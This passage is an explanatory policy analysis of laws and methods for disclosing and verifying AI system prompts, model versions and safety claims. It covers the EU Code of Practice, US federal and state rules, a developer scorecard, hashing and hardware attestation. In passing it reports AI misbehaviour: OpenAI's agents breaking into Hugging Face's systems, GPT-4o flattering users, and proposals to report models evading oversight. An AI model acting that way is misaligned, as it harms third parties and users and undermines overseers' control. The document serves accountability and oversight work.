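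Signatories write a Model Report for each such model and give it to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's architecture, training and versions, and specifies how the developer intends the model to behave. This specification must contain principles, rankings, refusal topics and "the system prompt".

That wording is unclear, because one model can run under many system prompts. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that signatories must provide the prompts for all their own AI systems that use the model, including websites, mobile apps and the API. His reading is not official.

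He reasons from the rule's purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Seeing only one product's prompt could mislead the Office. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt includes an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, but its API prompt does not. An official who saw only one of them would misjudge how xAI guards against political manipulation in the other product.

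Chan's other argument rests on the Code's recitals, in which signatories accept that assessing risk includes the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it. He thinks that even if both arguments fail, the AI Office could probably request the prompts under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to document how they build the model into AI systems.

The purpose argument makes a stronger case that one prompt is often too few than that the Office needs all of them. Chan uses the same purpose to limit other parts of the specification, arguing that developers need to describe only the principles and conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. By that logic, a developer could leave out the prompt of a recipe app. The best reply is probably that the Office cannot know which prompts are harmless until it has read them, and that sending a few extra pages takes a developer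 very little effort.

If Chan is right, the AI Office should see more than the public does. The Code defines a system prompt as the instructions, guidelines and contextual information that a model receives before a user's interaction begins. That definition appears to cover xAI's persona prompts and the unpublished blocks that seem to follow Anthropic's core prompt.

Even if every signatory complied fully, the report would not include the insurer's prompt, with its line about waiting for a plumber. Chan thinks the Code generally does not require disclosure of downstream developers' prompts, because a model's developer cannot foresee before release what its customers will write. Those customers may also have no systemic-risk duties of their own.

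The AI Office also has to know whether the prompts it receives are the ones in use. Chan suggests asking signatories whether their submissions are current, comparing the submissions with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and requesting documents on how signatories prevent unauthorised edits. Asking relies on the signatory's honesty, and Chan acknowledges that extracted prompts can be unreliable. The documents could be the most useful, since a firm that cannot explain who may edit its live prompt is unlikely to have an accurate copy to submit.

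### When a developer must update its report

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office believes a firm is acting in good faith, the firm can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim one immediately. The interim report must justify the risks and describe any material change in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the system prompt. The Office could therefore receive the prompt three weeks after the public starts using the model.

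After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of what could do this include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses and serious incidents. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and must reach the AI Office within five business days. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

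Measure 7.6 of the Code requires versions, change logs and triggers for re-evaluation for the Model Report, which contains the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues therefore go too far when they object, in their study of prompt governance, that the Code requires none of these when a developer updates a system prompt. But they are right that a prompt edit does not by itself trigger an update to the report. A developer could rewrite its prompt every week and report nothing between six-monthly updates, as long as it believed its risk assessment still held.

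The triggers are also designed for changes that make a model more dangerous, whereas most of the faults that firms have admitted to made their products worse. The Code lists an increase in computing power as an example of a material change, but not a decrease, such as when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting in Claude Code in March 2026. Similarly, a router that sends users to the wrong servers would not normally undermine a safety case about biological weapons.

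OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is a harder case. It came from further training, which is on the list, and it validated users' anger and impulses, which a strict reader might call harmful manipulation. But OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it probably would not have concluded that the change undermined its risk assessment.

### The Commission's powers

The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for their first year. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers if the discussions are not enough.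 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They are the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, but a request is not a finding that a firm has broken the law.

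The power to evaluate models is an important check on what developers write, but evaluators would also need access to finished products, because tests through the API would have missed the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code.

Which authority enforces the rules for a chatbot depends partly on who made its model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including the insurer's assistant. The Commission warns that effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

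The insurer can use a dedicated channel to report a model provider that breaks the rules, and employees of AI firms can use a confidential whistleblower tool. These channels may matter more than routine inspections, since a firm that builds on a model every day is well placed to notice missing documentation. However, missing information is a breach only if the law requires the provider to disclose it, and Annex XII does not list hidden prompts.

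### What US federal agencies ask for

The main US federal rules on disclosing system prompts apply to government purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so the order does not require them to disclose the prompt.

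The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". On one reading, a vendor could keep a slanted instruction as long as users can easily read it. Disclosure would then help make the product lawful to buy, giving the vendor a reason to publish its prompt to users as well as show it to the agency.

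In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model: an acceptable use policy; summary cards describing the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The list does not include system prompts.

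An agency that decides it needs more can use an optional list that covers much more of the deployed system, including system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, bias test results, and any training done outside the United States. The list also covers changes a vendor has made to another firm's model through its own prompts, filters or fine-tuning. OMB suggests that products for the public may need this extra documentation, but leaves the decision to each agency.

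Suppose a federal benefits office buys a chatbot from a reseller that has added its own prompt to a developer's model. The minimum request would produce the developer's model card, which usually does not contain a prompt. If the reseller's prompt discourages people from appealing, the office would find that instruction only if it used the optional list. OMB warns that a reseller's access to information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, but a reseller can always provide its own prompt.

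OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. Agencies should consider, but need not require, new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. Contracts should make compliance with the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a breach. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts weak scrutiny. Agencies must add the requirements to those contracts only "to the extent practicable".

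Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued instructions to its buyers in May. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Neumann and colleagues found that Britain's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, for public sector projects, calls for documentation of models, datasets and system prompts. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is testing language models for evaluating bids for government contracts, and plans to control changes to the models, prompts and data it uses. These documents are guidance for public bodies, so they would not apply to a private insurer.

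### California, New York and Illinois

Several California laws require AI disclosures. Some resemble Article 50 in requiring labels on AI-generated content or a notice that a companion chatbot is not human. Two others, which took effect in January 2026, require developers to disclose information about their training data (AB 2013) and safety practices (SB 53). AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, applies to any developer of generative AI that Californians can use. The training data summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether it used synthetic data.

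AB 2013 covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by retraining or fine-tuning it. A firm that trains another company's model further, as Cursor did with Kimi, could therefore have to publish its own summary of the training data it used. The developer must publish the documentation before each release and each substantial modification. But the law creates no inspector, sets no specific penalty, and requires nothing that would let an outsider check the summary against the data.

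SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These firms must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

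Firms can redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe the kind of information removed and keep the unredacted versions for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 does not require firms to disclose system prompts, and the harm from an assistant misstating a claims deadline is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

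New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which SB 53 does not require. Audits are useful because a regulator cannot tell from a safety plan alone whether the firm follows it. But an audit covers only the layers in its scope, so an auditor checking a developer's safety plan has no reason to read the home insurer's prompt.

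### Federal bills and pre-emption

In mid-September 2026 the United States had no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no general requirement that firms disclose dangerous AI behaviour they find in testing, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But public companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires firms to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads the public about the safety of its AI.

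The Commission could use that last power to check voluntary disclosures. If a firm published one system prompt and secretly ran another, the Commission might treat the published version as deceptive. It would first need evidence of the difference, and it does not routinely receive copies of live prompts.

Senators have proposed requiring firms to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that firms are taking reasonable precautions. Interest grew after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

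A federal law could also replace the state ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Overriding state law, known as pre-emption, would need an act of Congress or a rule from an agency with the legal authority to make it. If the national standard were weak, Californians would lose the training data summaries they have now. A strong standard could require deployers in every state to disclose their prompts, which none of these state laws does.

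### What the duties attach to

The table compares the rules. The last column lists who can test or challenge what a firm discloses.

| Rule | What it covers | Recipient | When the firm must update | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | High-risk systems: purpose, accuracy, planned changes | Deployer | Planned changes stated in advance | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The fact that a user is dealing with AI or AI-made content | User | Notice for each interaction | AI Office or national authorities |
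| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Model: design, training, tests | Authorities, on request | Kept up to date | AI Office, including tests of the model |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Model: uses, size, limits, data origins | Firms building on it | Kept up to date | AI Office, including after complaints |
| AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Training data | Public | Article 53 sets no interval | AI Office |
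| Code of Practice, Measure 7.1 | Model, specification and, on Chan's reading, all the developer's own prompts | AI Office | When the risk justification fails, and usually every six months | AI Office |
| OMB, minimum request | Use policy, summary cards, user resources | Federal agency | If the contract requires it | Agency |
| OMB, optional request | Prompts, filters, bias tests, vendor's changes | Federal agency | If the contract requires it | Agency |
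| California AB 2013 | Training data | Public | Before each release or substantial modification | No dedicated body |
| California SB 53 | Developer's safety framework, model's risks | Public, with incidents reported to the state | At each new or substantially modified model | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer's safety plan and incidents | Public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours | State authorities |

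Abraham and Bucknall are largely correct that legal duties attach mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. Article 53, AB 2013 and SB 53 concern a model, its training data or its developer's safety plans. A firm can change a router, a filter or a retrieved file without triggering any of these laws. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger, a duty to log such changes, would fill much of this gap.

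But several rules already go beyond the model. Article 50 applies to the finished product but requires little more than a label. Measure 7.1 covers developers' own prompts, but only for the most advanced models, and only the AI Office is guaranteed to see them. Article 13 and Annex IV cover whole systems and their software versions, but they have not taken effect and apply only to high-risk uses. OMB's list, which agencies can choose not to use, covers the most layers, including the changes a reseller makes to someone else's model.

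Lawmakers had practical reasons to start with the model. There are a few dozen large developers and many thousands of firms like the insurer, and a law can tie a duty to a new model's release date. If every small business had to file its chatbot's prompt, regulators would receive more documents than they could read. A lighter rule could require deployers to keep dated copies of their prompts, retrieved files and settings, and produce them when a customer disputes an answer or a regulator asks.

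Some overseers may not need a new law to see a system prompt. An insurance regulator can usually inspect an insurer's records under its ordinary powers, and those records could include the prompt. However, the insurer may not have kept the version from the day of the flood, and it cannot hand over a prompt that the developer never showed it.

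## The difference between disclosing something and making it verifiable

Suppose the insurance regulator demands the claims assistant's system prompt, and the insurer emails her two pages of text. The text may be the prompt now in use. It may also be last month's version, or a copy from which someone has deleted the line about waiting for a plumber. She cannot tell by reading it. Before she can rely on it, she needs three things:

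- a claim, which is a statement about the system specific enough to be true or false;
- a link, or binding, between the claim and the running version; and
- a test that does not depend on trusting the insurer.

A disclosure by itself supplies only the claim. It becomes verifiable when the regulator also has the link and the test.

### Having one without the others

Even if the two pages match the live prompt word for word, the regulator cannot tell that from the email, so she has to treat them with as much suspicion as a doctored copy. This is unfair to an honest insurer, which gets no extra credit for sending an accurate copy.

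A claim can also be verifiable without being useful. Secure hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running on it, and the regulator could use one to confirm that the host runs exactly the weights the developer released. Slides from Aalto University (2026) describe the limit of such hardware as "garbage in, attested garbage out". If the model tends to overlook exclusions on page 40 of a policy, the attestation confirms that the customer is using the genuine model but does not reveal this flaw.

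An overseer can verify some claims without learning what it needs to know. A developer might report that a fixed snapshot scored 94% on a general knowledge test, and publish the questions. The insurer can rerun the test and get about 94%, but it will not learn whether the assistant gives flooded customers the right deadline. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes a common pattern in which products do much worse on the varied data of real use than on the simple benchmark their makers advertise.

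A developer can even make something verifiable without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents a system that lets a developer prove chosen properties of its model and training data while keeping both secret, and anyone can check the proof later. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) builds similar proofs into the process of developing and running AI products, because the law requires firms to provide evidence about assets they want to protect.

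These proofs are only as informative as the statement the firm proves. For example, the insurer could prove that its prompt does not contain the word "plumber", and the regulator would still not know that a new line tells customers to wait for "a tradesman's report".

| What the regulator has | Claim | Link | Test | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate copy of the prompt, by email | Yes | No | No | What the insurer says its prompt is |
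| Proof that the host runs the released weights | Only about the file | Yes | Only for the file | The right model is running, however well it works |
| Repeatable test results for an old snapshot | Yes | No | Yes | How the assistant may have behaved before |
| A repeatable general knowledge score for the current snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing about claims deadlines |
| A zero-knowledge proof that one word is absent from the live prompt | Yes, but the text stays hidden | Yes | Yes | That word is absent, and a synonym may not be |

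### Source code and the visa lottery

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a program's source code, the most obvious way to make automated decisions transparent, is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

Disclosing source code is not enough to make a system verifiable, because most people cannot read code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011. Anyone could read the code, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, yet nobody identified the flaw until 2014. Code reveals even less about a machine learning system, because it shows the training method but not the decision rule, which is learned from data.

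People also can't tell from a published rule whether staff applied it to them. A traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search can read the selection rule and still suspect that an official chose her on a whim, because nothing links the rule to her own case. The flooded customer would have the same doubt about whether a published prompt was the one used in their case.

Source code is not necessary, according to Kroll and colleagues, because officials can instead prove that they applied an announced set of rules consistently, which the article calls procedural regularity. A process has it if:

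- the same rule produced every decision;
- officials fixed and recorded the rule before they knew whom it would affect;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision; and
- nobody with an interest in the result controls any random choices.

The article's main case is the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department allocates a limited number of visas at random. Publishing the lottery's program would not rule out cheating. A corrupt official could rerun the program until a friend won, trying thousands or millions of draws in minutes, and every draw would be consistent with the published code. Officials can prevent this by committing in advance, in a form they cannot later change, to the rule and to a source of random numbers outside their control.

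The claims assistant would fail most of these conditions. Because of routing, two customers may get different rules. Reproducing an answer is harder still, because language models generate text partly at random. Some APIs let a customer reduce this variation, for instance by fixing a number called a seed, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings work only within one snapshot and do not keep that snapshot in service.

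To reproduce the answer about the 30 days, a court would need a log of that day's configuration that the insurer could not have rewritten. Kroll and colleagues note that firms that need reliable records restrict access to them or send the records to a separate system. For the regulator's purposes, that system should belong to someone other than the insurer.

Procedural regularity does not make the rule a good one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that told every customer to wait for a plumber would be procedurally regular. The argument that disclosure is unnecessary is strongest for properties that someone has already thought to specify. In the New York DNA case, nobody would have thought to ask for proof that the program kept all its data, and someone had to read the code to discover that it discarded some.

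### From principles to precise claims

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to hold the companies to them, which led to accusations of "ethics washing." In response, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged developers to make claims precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. It also suggested ways to produce such evidence about safety, security, fairness and privacy.

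The insurer might state a principle such as "we are committed to honest service", which no test could prove false. A verifiable claim would be that the assistant states the deadline when answering at least 190 of 200 agreed questions about burst pipes. The regulator can ask the assistant these questions herself. If it states the deadline in only 140 answers, the claim is false, and the insurer cannot argue that she misunderstood its values.

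Claims about a model's outputs are easier to verify than claims about its internal workings. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, examines seven laws and policy documents, including Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. It argues that such rules now presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and does not deceive. Test results and system cards (developers' reports on a model's safety) describe outputs that people can observe, and developers did not design them to establish what goes on inside a model. The paper proposes a pilot scheme to collect evidence from the model's internal workings. Until such evidence is reliable, a developer could prove that its safety report is about the model it is running and still have no way to test the report's most serious claims.

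### How developers score

Abraham and Bucknall measured how far developers provide the link. Their scorecard covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, all of which run a public API, publish some safety documentation and plausibly fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. Yes-or-no questions are worth one point, and questions answered with a number, such as how many days' notice customers get before a model is retired, are worth up to three.

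The researchers finalized the questions before scoring and used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. One researcher scored the developers and attached a source, date and quoted passage to every score, which produced more than 270 rows of evidence. Where current documents were insufficient, the researcher consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. The other researcher then audited whether the evidence justified the scores. If all nine developers got zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

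The mean score was 16.4 out of 37.

| Developer | Score | Share of possible points | Publishes safety figures | Names the snapshot it evaluated | Terms on benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | Yes | No | Broad ban on competing use |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | Yes | No | Explicit ban |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | Yes | Partly | Broad ban on competing use |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | Yes | No | Broad ban on competing use |
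| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | Yes | No | Broad ban on competing use |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | No | No | Broad ban on competing use |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | No | No | Scored as allowed |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | Yes | No | Scored as allowed |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | Yes | No | Scored as allowed |

Cohere has a higher percentage than OpenAI because it runs no comparable chatbot, so two of the questions do not apply to it. The totals are a poor guide to verifiability because a developer can earn three points for giving long notice before retiring a model, but only one for letting outsiders trace an answer back to a safety report. OpenAI has the highest total but no points for this kind of tracing.

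Despite the low scores, seven of the nine developers publish numerical results from safety tests, and six compare the safety of successive versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in its earlier reporting. Abraham and Bucknall call this "transparency without verifiability". The disclosures lack a chain of custody, an unbroken and checkable link from the version the developer evaluated to the version it serves. The term comes from criminal evidence, where a laboratory's finding about a blood sample is no use unless someone can show that the sample came from the scene.

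The researchers looked for this chain by checking whether each developer's latest safety document names the exact version tested, whether customers can still request that version, and whether outsiders could repeat the tests from the description. They also tried to trace an API response back to the evaluation, and looked for a content policy tied to a particular version. None of the nine developers had a complete chain or tied its content policy to a version.

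Anthropic comes closest. Its model names have referred to fixed snapshots since Claude 4.6, and the Opus 4.7 card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. For certain dangerous capabilities, however, the card reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to decide whether a model is safe to release, but the resulting scores do not describe the model that customers get.

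Someone who trusts Anthropic could therefore match a response from Opus 4.7 to its safety card. Abraham and Bucknall still give Anthropic no point for this link, because the model name in the response is also an unverified claim by Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check whether the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name are the ones Anthropic tested. The other eight developers would first have to name the tested snapshot, which would take one line in a document.

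### Tracing a GPT-5 answer

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show where the chain breaks because it is more thoroughly documented than most models. Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on GPT-5 and an auditor wants to know whether OpenAI's published safety scores apply to the assistant.

The GPT-5 system card reports, for each category of harmful content, the share of answers that were not unsafe. The scores are for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models whose members can change.

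The insurer's software requests a model by the name of a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. The auditor might reasonably guess the August 7 snapshot, since GPT-5 launched that day, but she cannot confirm it.

Next she sends a request through the API, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. OpenAI's software writes that name, so it is not evidence of which weights, hidden instructions and filters produced the text. Simon Willison had found in a test that GPT-5 requests carried instructions she would not have found in the card or the API customer's own prompt.

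She then looks for the rules on what the model should refuse. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so she can't tell which revision applied when OpenAI ran its tests, or whether it still applies.

Her last option is to rerun the safety tests and compare the results with the card. OpenAI's terms restrict using its service to develop competing products, and she would need to ask a lawyer whether publishing a benchmark counts as developing one. It probably doesn't if she works for a regulator, but it might if she works for a university laboratory that also trains models.

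A firm can publish many documents and still control who may test the claims in them. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, although it has the highest scorecard percentage of the nine. Together AI, the host that states its models' precision, also bans benchmarking.

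Abraham and Bucknall do not think that technical obstacles explain the broken chain. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later request the identical version. This is good evidence that hosts can provide fixed, permanent names, but weaker evidence that outsiders could fully verify a closed model. Someone who sees only the model's answers still has to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

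### How far to trust the scores

One researcher scored the developers by judgement, and the second author checked the evidence but did not score them independently. Another scorer might have moved a developer up or down by a few points, so the order of the middle group means little. The finding that no developer offers a complete chain is more reliable, because a single counterexample would disprove it and the researchers looked for one without success.

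Because the study used only public evidence, a zero means an outsider could not find the information. OpenAI may keep an internal record linking every GPT-5 answer to an exact snapshot and its tests, and a regulator with legal powers could ask for it. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the study, so its scoring relied more on documentation. We can learn very little from the hosts' scores, since there were only four questions and six of the seven hosts got three of them right.

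*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached the same result with a different sample of seven developers and six hosts. It also used a different criterion for a full chain of custody, under which a provider must name the version it evaluated, show in the API which version is answering, and explain when a change would lead it to repeat the tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers did all this in public documents. Both studies rely on public documents, so their agreement does not rule out good records inside the companies.

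The ICML paper also tested running systems. It sent the same requests repeatedly for 30 days, compared services offering DeepSeek V3, tried several languages on a single deployment, and examined cases in which a system redirected an unsafe request without refusing it. Behaviour varied with the language, the service and the date. The researchers could not say why, because no public record tied any of these systems to a particular evaluated version. Without such a record, an auditor who gets a worse result than the safety report cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated, the host altered the model, or her own test was at fault.

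### When verification misleads

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that better verification, the apparent remedy for broken chains of custody, can make accountability worse. They agree that developers are tempted to misrepresent their systems and that secrecy helps them do so, but they criticize the cryptographic and statistical methods that researchers have designed in response. To build such a method, designers must translate a messy governance question into something a computer can check, and Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind this translation contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest firms can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people then trust a process that does not deserve it. The critique comes from within the field, since Paris is writing a doctoral thesis on using cryptography to verify claims about AI.

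The claims assistant shows how this could happen. The regulator wants to know whether the assistant treats customers fairly. That is too vague to prove, so she and the insurer settle on a narrower statement, that the prompt contains no instruction to refuse or discourage valid claims. An expert approves the prompt line by line, and the insurer then proves mathematically that every line of the live prompt is one the expert approved. The proof is sound, but the expert has let the plumber line through, as a certifier might. The proof reassures the regulator, so she moves on to another company. Without it, she might have tested the assistant.

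*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cryptographic certificate often covers only a fixed set of audit data, so its guarantee may not hold once the model is in use. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, which starts from insurance, describes a similar problem with tools that explain a model's decisions. Companies can show regulators satisfying explanations without changing the underlying decisions, which the article calls "interpretability arbitrage".

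The critique is strongest where a technical proof replaces other checks. It is a weaker reason to prefer disclosure without proof, because an unverified prompt can give a regulator the same false reassurance and is easier for a dishonest firm to produce. Paris and colleagues want the field to keep working on verification, drawing on more disciplines and developing rigorous checks that include non-technical ones. For the claims assistant, these could include an interview with the manager who wrote the plumber line.

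*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply, though it addresses a different question: whether people must be able to explain a model's internals before using it in sensitive fields. It argues that verification should decide this, provided that the verification applies to one field of use, independent parties can check it, monitoring continues, people can contest it and authorities can revoke it. If the regulator's approval of the insurer had met these conditions, a customer who missed her deadline could have challenged it. This would limit the damage from a badly chosen claim, but only after someone had been harmed and complained.

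### Proving only what is easy to prove

Requiring verifiability also changes what firms choose to reveal. It is much easier to prove a file's identity or the precision of the weights than to prove whether an assistant discourages claims. If regulators gave credit only for proven facts, a firm could publish a long list of hashes and stop describing its product's weaknesses.

Outsiders cannot fully check some of the most useful disclosures about AI systems. For example, they cannot confirm most of Anthropic's account of the router that sent requests to the wrong servers, or most of OpenAI's account of why GPT-4o began to flatter people. Both accounts are still more credible than a typical product announcement because the companies were admitting mistakes. A rule that ignored unproven statements would give firms less reason to write such accounts, which would be a serious loss.

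One answer is to let the regulator choose the questions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes a design in which the developer selects which properties to reveal, but a regulator could instead publish a list of required claims and make firms respond to every item. A firm that could not prove an answer would still have to give it and mark it as unverified, just as a bill of materials should mark a component as unknown or withheld. The regulator would then know which claims rest on the firm's word and could spend its testing budget on those.

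Many claims that nobody can prove are easy to refute. Testing cannot establish that the assistant always states the correct deadline, but one saved conversation with the wrong deadline disproves this. Specific claims are therefore useful even without proof, provided that the firm faces a penalty when someone produces a counterexample. A regulator should not accept vague claims as answers, such as the insurer's commitment to honest service, because they do not expose the firm to that penalty.

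A firm has to record which version of its system a claim describes when it makes the claim, because nobody can establish that link afterwards. A regulator who receives a claim today can test it next year if she knows which version it described and the firm has preserved that version. If the insurer deposits a dated copy of each prompt and policy file with an independent party, it doesn't have to publish the files or prove anything about them now.

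## Ways to check that a disclosure is true

An insurer can deposit a hash of each prompt with an independent party instead of the prompt itself, so that it doesn't have to trust that party to keep the text secret. Of the ways to check a disclosure, hashing takes the fewest resources. An overseer can also rely on signed statements from secure hardware, on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular reply, or on tests in which she questions the system herself. Some questions about a system can be answered only by an auditor with more access than any customer gets.

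### Fixing a text with a hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Suppose that on 1 September the insurer generates a long random string, puts it in front of its system prompt, hashes the two together and sends the regulator the resulting code. She cannot recover the prompt from the code. In October the flooded customer complains, and the regulator asks for the September prompt. The insurer sends the prompt and the random string, and she hashes them together. If the result matches the code she received in September, this is the prompt the insurer committed to. If someone has removed the plumber line since then, the codes will differ.

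The random string stops people from guessing the prompt. Many prompts follow templates, so without the string, a competitor who saw the hash could hash a million likely versions and look for a match.

A firm can also commit to many files at once and later reveal only one. It hashes each file with a random string, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. With 1,024 policy files there are ten rounds of pairing, so the insurer can show that a file was in the set by supplying that file, its random string and ten hashes. The customer could then confirm that the passage with the 30-day deadline was in the index on the day she asked, without seeing any other document.

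A matching hash proves that the text existed in that form when the insurer committed to it, but not that the assistant used it. The insurer could commit to an acceptable prompt and run a different one. It could commit to two prompts and reveal whichever looks better, unless the regulator accepts only one numbered entry per version. It could also claim to have lost the random string, so the rules would have to treat a missing string as a breach. The method costs almost nothing and works for anything a firm can store as a file, including weights, filter rules and training data.

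Replicate uses hashes as version names, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest link between a name and a version that they observed. These hashes make cheating easier to prove. A provider can point an ordinary name such as deepseek-chat to a new model without lying, because the name doesn't specify a version. Serving different files under an old hash would be a lie, and a court or an employee with the files could prove it.

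### Attestation by secure hardware

As the machine starts, the chip prepares for attestation by hashing each program before running it and combining the hashes into one code, called a measurement. The user's device sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, using a private key that the manufacturer built into it, and the device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number shows that the attestation is new and not a replay of an old one. Finally, the device looks up the measurement in a list of known software versions. The user needs this list to tell which software the measurement represents.

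Apple automated these steps in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public log, from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose measurement is in the log. Apple could still release software that misused people's data, but only where outsiders could find it. The system is meant to protect privacy, not to check the quality of the answers.

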